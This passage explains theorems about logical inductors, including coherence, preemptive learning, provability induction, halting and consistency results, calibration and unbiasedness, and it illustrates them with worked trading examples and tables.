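from some day $s$ on, and empty before that. By day $s$ the prices have come close enough to their limits that the gap is always at least some $\varepsilon$, and the process has revealed the exclusion. In every plausible world the trader is then worth at least $\varepsilon(n-s)$ after day $n$. The proof is short because two of the usual difficulties don't arise. The order is the same every day, so it needs no threshold indicators. And each bundle has the same value in all plausible worlds from the moment the trader acquires it, so no cap on shares is necessary.

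Other laws of probability follow from the three conditions. Since "$\psi$ or not $\psi$" is a theorem and $\psi$ and $\neg\psi$ exclude each other, $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\neg\psi) = 1-\mathbb{P}_\infty(\psi)$. If $\Gamma$ proves that $\phi$ implies $\psi$, then $\phi$ and $\neg\psi$ exclude each other, so their limiting prices sum to at most 1, and $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)\le\mathbb{P}_\infty(\psi)$. This inequality holds even if $\Gamma$ can settle neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$.

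*Market Logic I*, a LessWrong post, argues that classical logic and classical probability are assumptions of the framework and that logical induction gives no evidence for them. The post describes an earlier draft with explicit rules for exchanging shares. If $S$ costs 50 cents and "not $S$" costs 45, a trader buys a fifth of a share of each for 19 cents and exchanges the pair with the market maker for 20 cents. In the published criterion, plausible worlds have the same effect as these rules, because by definition they make exactly one of the two sentences true. If the definition admitted worlds in which both were false, the trader could lose all 19 cents. The post is therefore right that the framework assumes classical logic, which enters through the valuation of shares. Limit coherence adds the narrower result that if classical truth tables determine what bets are worth, prices that resist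 efficient traders must end up obeying the laws of probability. Ramsey's and de Finetti's arguments also assume these truth tables.

Coherence is not enough to make a market a logical inductor. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, an Alignment Forum post, reports that any market whose prices never change can be exploited by some trader, even if those prices are the limiting prices of a logical inductor. At the limiting prices, this trader cannot gain in every world. The prices are an average over consistent worlds, so each trade is worth zero on average, and a gain in some worlds always comes with a loss in others. The post suggests that the criterion may be too strong, since it seems to restrict how prices approach their limits instead of the limits themselves. It also sorts the 2016 proofs into "no arbitrage" arguments, about gains in all possible worlds, and "Occamian"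 ones, about prices that are far too low. The proofs in this section are "no arbitrage" arguments.

### Exactly one of three

Limit coherence does not restrict the prices on any particular day. Suppose a program `prg` takes a very long time to run on the input 7. A market could price both "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" at 1 dollar until the deductive process reveals the output, correct itself the next day, and still have coherent limits. But long before the program finishes, one can see that the two claims exclude each other.

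Suppose that `prg` outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, that its running time grows very fast, and that $\Gamma$ cannot prove the general claim about its outputs. For each $n$, $\Gamma$ can still prove that exactly one of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" is true, if only by tracing the whole computation. If the three sentences cost 50, 30 and 30 cents on day $n$, a trader sells one share of each for a total of 1.10 dollars. Exactly one of the sentences is true, so the trader will owe 1 dollar and keep 10 cents, although nobody can yet tell which share it will have to pay for. If the three cost 90 cents together, it would buy one share of each instead.

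The 10-cent profit is not guaranteed immediately, because until the process has revealed enough, some plausible world may make all three sentences true, leaving the trader down 1.90 dollars. A new trio arrives every day, and each may take longer to settle than the last, so unsettled positions can pile up without limit. A result that Garrabrant and colleagues call the return-on-investment lemma removes this obstacle. It applies when a fast program can write out a sequence of traders, one starting each day, and each is sure to eventually gain at least a fixed fraction of the total amount it trades. In a logical inductor, those amounts must then shrink to zero. The proof merges the traders into one, which follows each new trader at a reduced scale while earlier ones still have open positions, so that all its open positions together never exceed one share's worth. Once a trader's gain is certain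 in every plausible world, the merged trader can use that part of its limit again. If the amounts did not shrink to zero, it would collect such gains without end and exploit the market. Here each trader trades three shares and eventually gains at least 10 cents, a return of at least one thirtieth. The trio therefore cannot cost 1.10 dollars or more on infinitely many days, and the same argument works for any other fixed margin.

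In general, take $k$ efficiently computable sequences of sentences such that, for every $n$, $\Gamma$ proves that exactly one of $\phi^1_n,\dots,\phi^k_n$ is true. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi^1_n)+\dots+\mathbb{P}_n(\phi^k_n) \to 1.$$

The theorem fixes only the sum of the prices, so the individual prices can still change as the market incorporates other evidence about `prg`.

### Affine combinations

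Many other relations can be put in the same form. An *affine combination* is an expression

$$A = c + \alpha_1\phi_1+\dots+\alpha_k\phi_k$$

with numbers $c,\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$. Its price $\mathbb{P}_n(A)$ comes from putting the day's prices in place of the sentences, and its value $\mathbb{W}(A)$ in a world comes from putting in 1 for true and 0 for false. To buy one unit of $A$ is to buy $\alpha_i$ shares of each $\phi_i$, or to sell them where $\alpha_i$ is negative. The constant cancels, and the buyer gains the difference between the value of $A$ and its price.

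For the three outputs, let $A_n$ be 1 minus the sum of the three sentences. Exactly one of the sentences is true in every consistent world, so $A_n$ is worth $1-1=0$. When the sentences are priced at 50, 30 and 30 cents, the price of $A_n$ is $1-1.10=-0.10$ dollars. A trader who buys $A_n$ therefore receives 10 cents for something worth nothing, which is the same trade as the sale described above.

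Traders can use an implication in the same way. Suppose that whenever a program `helper` returns an error on input $n$, `prg` outputs 0. Let $B_n$ be "prg(n) = 0" minus "helper(n) = error". It is worth 0 or 1 in every consistent world, because the implication rules out $-1$. If "prg(n) = 0" costs 25 cents and "helper(n) = error" costs 40, $B_n$ costs $-15$ cents. Its buyer gains 15 cents if both sentences are true or both are false, and 1.15 dollars if only "prg(n) = 0" is true. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe seven sequences of sentences in which exactly three of each day's seven sentences are true. Proofs and new evidence may move the seven prices, but their sum has to stay close to 3.

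The coefficients may change from day to day and may depend continuously on the market's prices, as long as they are market-generable, which means that a fast program can write down the formulas for them. The theorems also require that the absolute values of the coefficients, including the constant, add up to no more than some fixed bound on every day. Without this bound, the theorems would require pricing errors to shrink faster than every polynomial rate, which is much stronger than requiring them to vanish. For example, suppose provable sentences $\phi_n$ cost $1-1/n$ on day $n$. Their prices tend to 1, as they should, but the combination $n\phi_n - n$ is worth 0 in every consistent world and costs $-1$ every day.

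### Buying what will later cost more

Let $A_1,A_2,\dots$ be a bounded, market-generable sequence of affine combinations. Write $\mathrm{high}_n$ for the highest price that $A_n$ reaches on day $n$ or later, and $\mathrm{low}_n$ for the lowest. The *limit inferior* of a sequence, $\liminf$, is the lowest value to which it keeps coming arbitrarily close, and the *limit superior*, $\limsup$, is the highest. The theorem of *preemptive learning* states that

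$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,\mathrm{high}_n=\liminf_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(A_n), \qquad \limsup_{n\to\infty}\,\mathrm{low}_n=\limsup_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(A_n).$$

One example is the sequence of sentences "digit number $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ of pi is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the digits are far out of reach. If the market always ends up pricing such a sentence at 10 cents for a while before the digit becomes known, then the highest later price is at least 10 cents and the lowest is at most 10 cents, so by the two equations the price on day $n$ must tend to 10 cents. This theorem does not establish whether the market ever reaches 10 cents on such sentences.

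One half of the first equation is trivial, because the price on day $n$ cannot exceed the highest price from day $n$ on. If the other half fails, there are rational numbers $b$ and $\varepsilon>0$ such that $A_n$ costs less than $b-\varepsilon$ on day $n$ for infinitely many $n$, although for every $n$ after some day $s$ its price rises above $b+\varepsilon$ on some later day. Scale the combinations down so that none contains more than one share in total. For each $k > s$, a separate trader deals only in $A_k$. On day $k$ it buys the fraction

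$$U_k=\mathrm{Ind}_{\varepsilon/2}\big(\mathbb{P}_k(A_k)<b-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big)$$

of a unit, and on each later day $n$ it sells the fraction

$$F_n=\mathrm{Ind}_{\varepsilon/2}\big(\mathbb{P}_n(A_k)>b+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big)\cdot\Big(1-\sum_{k<i<n}F_i\Big)$$

of that purchase. The bracket is the part that it has not sold yet. When the price of $A_k$ passes $b+\varepsilon$, the indicator reaches 1 and the trader sells whatever is left.

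Suppose that $b=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and that $A_k$ is a single sentence with a price of 42 cents on day $k$. The indicator is 0.6, so the trader buys 0.6 of a share for 25.2 cents. When the price later reaches 57 cents, the indicator for selling is 0.4, so the trader sells 40% of its holding, or 0.24 of a share, for about 13.7 cents. When the price reaches 62 cents, it sells the remaining 0.36 for about 22.3 cents. It has made 10.8 cents on a total of 1.2 shares bought and sold, a return of 9%.

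After its last sale the trader holds no position in any sentence, so its profit is cash that no later proof can affect. That profit is at least $\varepsilon U_k$, because the trader bought below $b-\varepsilon/2$ and sold above $b+\varepsilon/2$. It bought at most $U_k$ shares and sold the same number, so its return is at least $\varepsilon/2$ of the amount traded. By the return-on-investment lemma, the amounts traded must tend to zero. But on infinitely many days $U_k=1$, and the price of $A_k$ later rises by more than $2\varepsilon$. Since the price of a share can rise by at most 1 dollar, $A_k$ must contain more than $2\varepsilon$ shares on each of those days. The amounts traded therefore do not tend to zero, a contradiction. Applying the result to $-A_n$ gives the equation for the limit superior.

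This argument doesn't depend on what the sentences mean or which of them $\Gamma$ can prove. The trader uses the market's later prices as its standard, and it would make the same profit even if those prices were badly wrong.

### Persistence and affine coherence

Preemptive learning concerns the price of $A_n$ on day $n$. A price could be right that day and slip later. *Persistence of knowledge* rules this out:

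$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,\mathrm{low}_n=\liminf_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_\infty(A_n),$$

and likewise with $\limsup$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. For single sentences it follows that if the limiting prices of $\phi_n$ approach an efficiently computable sequence $p_n$, then for large $n$ the price of $\phi_n$ stays close to $p_n$ on day $n$ and on every day after it.

No new trader is necessary, because one can apply preemptive learning to a different sequence of combinations. Suppose persistence fails, so that for some rational $b$ and $\varepsilon>0$ the limiting price of $A_n$ is above $b+\varepsilon$ for every $n>s$, but infinitely many of the combinations cost less than $b-\varepsilon$ on some day after their own. On day $m$, go through $A_{s+1},\dots,A_m$ in order and give each a weight

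$$w_n=\mathrm{Ind}_{\varepsilon/2}\big(\mathbb{P}_m(A_n)<b-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big)\cdot\Big(1-\sum_{s<j<n}w_j\Big).$$

The weights add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 if any combination costs less than $b-\varepsilon$ that day. Let $B_m$ be the weighted sum of the combinations, plus $b$ times the leftover weight.

On day $m$, the price of $B_m$ is at most $b$, and on infinitely many days it is at most $b-\varepsilon/2$, because all its weight is then on underpriced combinations. But its limiting price is always at least $b$, because each $A_n$ in it has a limiting price above $b+\varepsilon$ and the constant contributes its share of $b$. So on infinitely many days $m$, the price of $B_m$ is at least $\varepsilon/2$ below its limiting price, which contradicts preemptive learning. That theorem applies to the new sequence since its coefficients are bounded and a program can write the formula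 for $B_m$ in polynomial time, because the formula involves at most $m$ earlier combinations.

*Affine coherence* then links the day's prices to the truth. Here $\mathbb{W}$ ranges over the worlds consistent with $\Gamma$:

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\,\inf_{\mathbb{W}}\mathbb{W}(A_n)\;\le\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_\infty(A_n)\;\le\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(A_n),$$

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(A_n)\;\le\;\limsup_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_\infty(A_n)\;\le\;\limsup_{n\to\infty}\,\sup_{\mathbb{W}}\mathbb{W}(A_n).$$

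Limit coherence implies that the limiting price of $A_n$ is an average of its values in consistent worlds, so it lies within their range. This gives the inequalities between values in worlds and limiting prices. The other inequalities come from preemptive learning, since the limiting price is at most the highest price from day $n$ on and at least the lowest.

If, for all $n$, $A_n$ has the same value $v$ in every consistent world, the two lines together give $\mathbb{P}_n(A_n)\to v$. Taking $v=0$ and $A_n$ equal to 1 minus the sum of the three outputs of `prg` gives the theorem on exclusive and exhaustive sentences. Taking $v=1$ and $A_n=\phi_n$, where each $\phi_n$ is a theorem of $\Gamma$, gives provability induction, which states that if the sequence of theorems is efficiently computable, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ tends to 1 as $n$ grows, however long the proofs are.

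The inequalities are also useful when worlds disagree. Suppose each $\phi_n$ provably implies $\phi_{n+1}$. Their limiting prices never decrease, so they converge to some number $p$, and by affine coherence $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ also converges to $p$. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others had earlier made this convergence one of three conditions for inductive coherence, a notion of approximate coherence. The other two are that the price of a contradiction tends to 0 and that the sum of the prices of three exclusive and exhaustive sentences tends to 1. Every logical inductor meets all three.

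### Which theorems need a trader of their own

Most proofs in this section reuse earlier results. The table lists the theorems in an order where each depends only on those above it.

| Theorem | Rests on | New trader |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | the criterion alone | buys low and sells high in one sentence |
| Limit coherence | convergence | one fixed daily order for each way of failing |
| Return-on-investment lemma | the criterion alone | runs many traders and reuses their budgets |
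| Preemptive learning | the lemma | buys a combination and sells it after its price has risen |
| Persistence of knowledge | convergence and preemptive learning | none |
| Affine coherence | limit coherence and preemptive learning | none |
| Exclusive and exhaustive sentences | affine coherence | none |
| Provability induction | affine coherence | none |
| Halting and finite consistency | provability induction | none |

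These properties can also be proved in other orders. Convergence, as already shown, also follows from preemptive learning. One can prove affine coherence directly, with a trader that buys an underpriced combination and holds it until its value is high enough in every plausible world. Applying affine coherence to constant sequences then gives limit coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues also derive provability induction from a theorem about random-looking sequences, by treating a list of theorems as a sequence whose sentences are true 100% of the time.

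A corollary has the same weaknesses as the trader used to prove it. Most of these theorems concern the price on day $n$, but none of them gives a day from which that price is close to the right one, and neither does the convergence theorem.

### Programs that run for ever

Applying provability induction to computer programs requires sentences that are quick to write and that $\Gamma$ can prove or refute. From here on, we assume that $\Gamma$ can represent computable functions and verify any finite computation, as PA can.

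Let $q_1,q_2,\dots$ be an efficiently computable sequence of programs with inputs $y_1,y_2,\dots$, such that $q_n$ never halts on $y_n$. Let $f$ be any computable function, and let $h_n$ be the sentence "$q_n$ halts on input $y_n$ within $f(n)$ steps". Then the price of $h_n$ on day $n$ tends to 0.

The first step of the proof is to show that $\Gamma$ refutes every $h_n$. A computer can calculate $f(n)$, run $q_n$ for that many steps, and confirm that it has not halted. This computation is finite, so $\Gamma$ proves its result, whether or not $\Gamma$ can prove that $q_n$ runs forever.

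Next, one checks that a program can write $h_n$ in polynomial time. The sentence contains the text of $q_n$, the input, the number $n$ and a definition of $f$, but not the value $f(n)$, so the program does not have to calculate that value. If $f(n)=\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$, the number of steps is too large to write in decimal, but $h_n$ has only a few more symbols than the program and input it contains.

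The sentences $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are therefore an efficiently computable sequence of refutable sentences. By provability induction, the prices of their negations converge to 1, so affine coherence gives $\mathbb{P}_n(h_n)\to 0$. The underlying trader sells $h_n$ whenever its price exceeds, say, 5 cents, and holds the position until the deductive process has ruled out halting within $f(n)$ steps.

Two other theorems have even shorter proofs. If every program in an efficiently computable sequence halts on its input, the record of each run is a finite proof that it halts, so the price on day $n$ of "the $n$th program halts" tends to 1 as $n$ grows, even if the programs run for billions of years. If $\Gamma$ proves that none of them halts, the price tends to 0. These theorems are consistent with Turing's proof that no program can decide in every case whether a program halts, because each assumes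 that all the programs in the sequence behave alike. None of the three theorems covers a sequence that mixes halting and non-halting programs with no fast way to separate them.

### Proofs of contradictions

Asking whether a theory is consistent also amounts to asking whether a program runs forever, if the program searches for a proof of a contradiction and halts when it finds one. Suppose $\Gamma$ is consistent and has a list of axioms that a computer can check, and let $f$ again be any computable function. Let $c_n$ be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from $\Gamma$ has $f(n)$ or fewer symbols".

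If proofs are written in an alphabet of $a\ge 2$ symbols, there are fewer than $a^{f(n)+1}$ strings of at most $f(n)$ symbols, and a computer can check whether each is a valid proof of a contradiction. Because $\Gamma$ is consistent, none of them is. $\Gamma$ can verify this finite search, so it proves $c_n$. As with halting, $c_n$ contains the definition of $f$ rather than the value $f(n)$, so the sequence is efficiently computable. By provability induction, $\mathbb{P}_n(c_n)\to 1$.

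Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not rule this out, because each $c_n$ concerns only finitely many strings. The theorem prevents a theory like PA from proving the single sentence that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction, and a logical inductor's price for that sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

The argument also works for a theory stronger than $\Gamma$. If ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, then an inductor over PA will come to assign a price near 1 dollar to the claim that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with at most $f(n)$ symbols. PA does not have to include the axioms of ZFC, because it only has to prove that no string in a finite list is such a proof.

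Garrabrant and colleagues concede that these two results are unimpressive on their own, because any algorithm that presumes every theory consistent until someone finds a contradiction would satisfy them. Such an algorithm fails on an efficiently computable list of *inconsistent* theories whose shortest contradictions grow quickly, since on day $n$ it would still presume that the $n$th theory is consistent. Each of these theories has a proof of a contradiction, and $\Gamma$ can check that proof however long it is. "The $n$th theory is inconsistent" is therefore a theorem of $\Gamma$ for every $n$, so a logical inductor's price for it on day $n$ must tend to 1.

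## Calibration and unbiasedness

The theorems about provable sentences start from a pattern in what $\Gamma$ proves and conclude that the prices come to follow it. We can also start from the prices and ask, for example, whether about 80% of the sentences that a logical inductor keeps pricing at 80 cents are true. A forecaster is *calibrated* if about a fraction $p$ of the claims to which it gives probability $p$ are true. If things that a forecaster calls 30% likely happen 80% of the time, its forecasts are not much use as probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the demand for calibration back at least to Pascal.

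### Why calibration is too weak

Suppose a forecaster has given 80% to 1,000 sentences, and only 600 of them are true. It can bring its record back to 80% by giving the same forecast to another 1,000 sentences that it knows to be true. Then 1,600 of the 2,000 sentences are true, exactly 80%, although the forecasts are 20 points too high on the first thousand and 20 points too low on the second. Garrabrant and colleagues use this trick to explain why calibration alone is not a strong property. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a survey, says a forecaster can achieve calibration by "strategic accounting" and gives a general rule for choosing forecasts that produce a good record whatever happens.

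A forecaster can also be calibrated without cheating and still miss an obvious pattern. Suppose it gives 60% to every sentence in a list, and 90% of the even-numbered sentences are true but only 30% of the odd-numbered ones. Overall 60% are true, so it is perfectly calibrated. *Predictions as statements and decisions*, a paper on defensive forecasting, has a similar example of a strategy that treats odd and even cases alike, and says the strategy lacks *resolution*.

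In both examples, anyone who checked the right part of the list would find the error. *Unbiasedness* is the stronger requirement that forecasts be correct on average on every part of the list that a certain kind of test can pick out. A calibration test picks out sentences only by their prices, while a test for bias can also use anything else that a fast program can compute.

### Picking out sentences with weights

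Garrabrant and colleagues describe these tests with a *divergent weighting*, a sequence of numbers $w_1, w_2, \dots$ between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. If every weight is 0 or 1, the weighting picks out an infinite subsequence. Weights in between count sentences partially, which gives a fuzzy subsequence. The sum must be infinite because finitely many mistakes do not make a market exploitable.

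The weighting must also be *market-generable*, which means that a program can write down, in time polynomial in $n$, an expressible feature whose value at the market's prices is $w_n$. Two examples are the weighting that is 1 on even days and 0 on odd days, and $\mathrm{Ind}_{0.01}(\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) > 0.5)$, which picks out the sentences priced above 50 cents on their own day. Traders use the same formulas to set the size of their orders, so a trader can turn any such weighting into a series of purchases, as the traders in the proofs below do.

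Because expressible features are continuous, the tests cannot use sharp cutoffs. Take sentences like the earlier $\chi$, each true exactly when its price on its own day is below 50 cents. If a sharp test puts prices below 50 cents in one group and all others in a second, the prices in each group are wrong by at least 50 cents, so no forecaster that gives one definite probability a day can pass. If the weights instead rise gradually from 0 at 50 cents on either side, prices very near 50 cents hardly count in either group, and a forecaster can pass by approaching 50 cents quickly.

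Forecasting theory made the same change earlier. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) credits Sham Kakade and Dean Foster with *weak calibration*, which replaces yes-or-no tests with continuous weights. Forecasters can guarantee weak calibration without randomising. According to *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), such forecasts stay calibrated even if an opponent sees each one before choosing the outcome. The sentence about its own price acts like this opponent, because its truth depends on the price.

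### Recurring unbiasedness

Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, each of which $\Gamma$ either proves or refutes. Let $t_n$ be 1 if $\Gamma$ proves $\phi_n$ and 0 if it refutes it, and write $W_n = w_1 + \dots + w_n$. The weighted average error after $n$ days is

$$\mathrm{Bias}_n = \frac{1}{W_n}\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\big(\mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i) - t_i\big),$$

which is positive when the prices have been too high and negative when they have been too low. *Recurring unbiasedness* is the theorem that for every market-generable divergent weighting, $\mathrm{Bias}_n$ has 0 as a limit point, so it comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If it converges at all, it therefore converges to 0.

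The market that prices every sentence at 60 cents fails this condition. With a weight of 1 on even days and 0 on odd days, its bias converges to $0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$. A market that pads its "80%" group with certainties also fails if a fast program can recognise them, because giving weight only to the certainties produces a bias of $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$.

*Recurring calibration* follows from a particular choice of weights. For rational numbers $a < b$ and a small $\delta > 0$, let $w_n$ be the smaller of $\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) > a)$ and $\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) < b)$. This weight is 0 unless the price lies between $a$ and $b$. Suppose that the weights have an infinite sum, so that prices in this range keep occurring. Rearranging the definition of the bias gives

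$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i t_i}{W_n} = \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i)}{W_n} - \mathrm{Bias}_n.$$

The left side is the frequency of truth among the sentences in the group. The first term on the right is an average of prices between $a$ and $b$, so it also lies between them. Since the bias returns to 0 infinitely often, the frequency of truth has a limit point in the interval from $a$ to $b$, and if it converges, its limit lies there. For example, if a logical inductor keeps pricing sentences between 79 and 81 cents, and the frequency of truth among them converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%.

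Both theorems require $\Gamma$ to decide each sentence, so they do not cover independent sentences. Recurring unbiasedness does extend to bounded affine combinations that have the same value in every consistent world. For example, applying it to $\phi_n - \psi_n$ rules out a lasting tendency to overrate one kind of sentence relative to another.

### Trading against a lasting bias

Suppose that recurring unbiasedness fails, so that 0 is not a limit point. Then there is an $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, from some day on, $\mathrm{Bias}_n$ is always more than $2\varepsilon$ away from 0. One more sentence can move the average by at most $2/W_n$, and this tends to 0 because the weights have an infinite sum. Eventually no single step is long enough to get from below $-2\varepsilon$ to above $2\varepsilon$, so the bias keeps one sign forever. Say that it is negative, which means that the sentences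 are too cheap. (If it is positive, the trader sells where it would otherwise buy.) For every $n$ from some day $N$ on,

$$\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\big(t_i - \mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i)\big) > 2\varepsilon\, W_n.$$

The left side is what a trader eventually earns by buying $w_i$ shares of $\phi_i$ on each day $i$ up to $n$. This profit has no upper limit, and if the deductive process settled every sentence by the following day, the trader would exploit the market. But the process may take longer and longer to settle them, so the number of unsettled shares the trader holds can grow without limit.

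The proof in the appendix therefore replaces the one trader that never stops buying with infinitely many that each buy one share over many days. For each $k \ge N$, trader $k$ starts on day $k$ and buys $\delta_k w_n$ shares of $\phi_n$ on each day $n$, where $\delta_k = \varepsilon/(1+k)$, until its purchases add up to one share. It can lose at most 1 dollar.

Each of these traders is guaranteed a profit, even though the inequality above counts from day 1 and trader $k$ starts on day $k$. A trader that bought at the rate $\delta_k w_n$ from day 1 until the day trader $k$ stops would buy at least one share, so its eventual profit would exceed $2\varepsilon$. Trader $k$ misses the first $k-1$ days, each of which could have added at most $\delta_k$ to its profit, and it cuts its last order short, which loses at most another $\delta_k$. These differences reduce its profit by at most $k\delta_k$,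 which is less than $\varepsilon$, so trader $k$ eventually gains more than $\varepsilon$ on one share.

For instance, suppose that all weights are 1 and that the average price is always more than 10 cents too low, so that $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Trader 99 buys 1/2,000 of a share a day from day 99 to day 2,098. Buying at this rate on all 2,098 days would eventually earn more than 10.4 cents, and the 98 missed days account for at most 4.9 cents of that, so the trader makes at least 5.5 cents. A trader that starts later places smaller orders over a longer period, so the days it missed never account for too much of the total.

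Every trader from $N$ on therefore has a return of at least $\varepsilon$ and trades exactly one share. This contradicts the return-on-investment lemma, under which the amounts such traders trade must shrink to zero. The lemma also handles shares that the deductive process has not yet settled. Its merged trader scales down each trader it adds according to how much the earlier ones still have in open positions, so its own open positions never exceed one share's worth.

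This caution limits what the proof can establish. The merged trader may have to wait a long time before it can fund another run of purchases, and each run ends when the trader has its share, whatever the average error is that day. The return is guaranteed only if the bias is negative at the end of every late run. If the bias returns to $-2\varepsilon$ infinitely often but is positive in between, many runs may lose money.

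### Clusters

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a sensible forecaster's average error never converges. The sentences come in *clusters* of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the $k$th cluster is the claim that the $\mathrm{Ack}(k,k)$th digit of pi is even, so the sentences in a cluster are all true or all false. These digits are too hard to compute, so a reasonable price for every sentence is 50 cents, and logical inductors approach that price if no fast method predicts the digits.

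Each block is about nine times as long as all earlier blocks together, so it makes up 90% of the sequence at the moment it ends. After a true block, the frequency of truth so far is at least 0.9, and after a false block it is at most 0.1. If the digits happened to be even, odd, even, odd and even, the record of a forecaster that always answers 50% would look like this:

| Block | Sentences | Truth value | True so far | Frequency of truth | Average error |
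|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | false | 1 of 11 | 0.09 | +0.41 |
| 3 | 100 | true | 101 of 111 | 0.91 | −0.41 |
| 4 | 1,000 | false | 101 of 1,111 | 0.09 | +0.41 |
| 5 | 10,000 | true | 10,101 of 11,111 | 0.91 | −0.41 |

By day 11,111 this forecaster has given 50% to more than eleven thousand sentences, and 91% of them are true. If the sixth digit is odd, its average error a hundred thousand days later is just as large in the other direction. Whenever the truth value changes from one block to the next, the average error passes close to 0, so 0 is a limit point, as recurring unbiasedness requires. But the error does not converge, and no theorem could guarantee convergence without also guaranteeing that the inductor predicts the digits.

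Garrabrant and colleagues judge the forecaster by its unconditional prices, even though the sentences in a block are not independent pieces of evidence. Given that the first sentence of a block is true, the second is certain, so one could check conditional probabilities instead. They reject this approach for logical induction because the quantity of interest is nearly always the probability of the sentence itself. The first $n-1$ sentences have $2^{n-1}$ possible patterns of truth values. Calculating the probability of the $n$th sentence from its probabilities given each pattern would combine exponentially many small errors, and the result would be useless. They instead look for weightings on which the average error of the unconditional prices converges.

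### When the answers arrive in time

The theorem of *unbiasedness from feedback* covers weightings where the inductor gets feedback. Let $f(1) < f(2) < \dots$ be the days on which the weighting may be above 0. The function $f$ must be a *deferral function*, which means that $f(n) > n$ for every $n$ and that a program can compute $f(n)$ in time polynomial in $f(n)$. A program must also be able to determine whether the sentence for day $f(n)$ is true in time proportional to $f(n+1)$, so that the answer is available by the next selected day. Under these conditions, $\mathrm{Bias}_n$ converges to 0 for every market-generable divergent weighting.

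The theorem adds something new only when $f(n+1)$ grows faster than any polynomial in $f(n)$, as it does if $f(n+1) = 2^{f(n)}$. The questions are then too hard for a polynomial-time program on the day the market first has to price them, but not by the next selected day. If the selected days are closer together, for example when $f(n+1)$ is at most the square of $f(n)$, a program can already find the answer in polynomial time on day $f(n)$, and affine coherence makes that day's price approach the truth.

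Even the clusters have a weighting like this. It picks one sentence, skips every day until a program has had time to compute the digit that sentence mentions, picks the sentence for that day, and so on. From an early point on, it picks at most one sentence from any block and skips enormous numbers of blocks entirely. On the sentences it picks, the difference between the average price and the frequency of truth tends to 0.

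### Betting a fraction of one's wealth

The proof uses a new trader. Suppose that the theorem fails with prices too low, so that the bias is below $-3\varepsilon$ infinitely often for some rational $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $1/6$. Call the selected days *rounds*. In round $i$, let $v_i$ be the weight, $t_i$ the truth value of that day's sentence, $u_i$ its price, and $u_i'$ the price of the same sentence one round later. The trader keeps track of a notional wealth $M_i$, which starts at 1 dollar. In each round it sells all the shares it bought in the previous round and buys $\varepsilon M_i v_i$ shares of the new sentence. Its wealth therefore changes by

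$$M_{i+1} = M_i\,\big(1 + \varepsilon\, v_i\,(u_i' - u_i)\big).$$

Feedback makes the resale worthwhile. By round $i+1$, a fast program can compute $t_i$ and write down the combination "the sentence from round $i$, minus $t_i$". This combination is worth 0 in every consistent world, so by affine coherence its price in round $i+1$ tends to 0 as $i$ grows, which means that $u_i'$ comes close to $t_i$. The trader can therefore resell the sentence for nearly $t_i$, even if the deductive process doesn't reveal it until much later.

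The trader never stakes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its wealth $M$. A share costs at most 1 dollar, so the trader loses at most that fraction in any round, and $M$ stays above 0. Since it started with a notional 1 dollar, it is never down by more than 1 dollar.

To show that its wealth has no upper limit, Garrabrant and colleagues take logarithms, which turn the product of all these factors into a sum. They use the inequality $\log(1+x) \ge x - x^2$, which holds when $x$ is between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. Let $V_n = v_1 + \dots + v_n$ be the total weight after $n$ rounds, and let $\mathrm{Bias}_n$ now stand for the average error after $n$ rounds. Then

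$$\log M_{n+1} \;\ge\; \varepsilon\sum_{i\le n} v_i\,(u_i' - u_i - \varepsilon) \;\ge\; \varepsilon\sum_{i\le n} v_i\,(t_i - u_i - 2\varepsilon) - C \;=\; \varepsilon V_n\,(-\mathrm{Bias}_n - 2\varepsilon) - C.$$

The second step replaces the resale price with the truth value, which introduces another error of up to $\varepsilon$. The constant $C$ covers the finitely many early rounds in which the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Whenever the bias is below $-3\varepsilon$, the last expression is at least $\varepsilon^2 V_n - C$. Since the bias is below $-3\varepsilon$ infinitely often and $V_n$ grows without limit, the trader's wealth has no upper bound, and the trader exploits the market.

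The trader must stake a fraction of its wealth because the prices are only guaranteed to be too low some of the time. In between, they may be too high for long stretches, and the trader cannot tell when one begins. Suppose the truth values of the selected sentences come in blocks like those of the clusters, the market prices every sentence at 50 cents, and each price reaches the truth by the next round. The table compares a trader that buys one share per round with one that stakes a fraction $\varepsilon = 0.1$ of its wealth, so its wealth grows by 5% in a true round and shrinks by 5% in a false one.

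| Rounds | Truth value | Net worth with one share a round | Wealth with fractional stakes, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | +0.50 | 1.05 |
| next 10 | false | −4.50 | 0.63 |
| next 100 | true | +45.50 | 82.67 |
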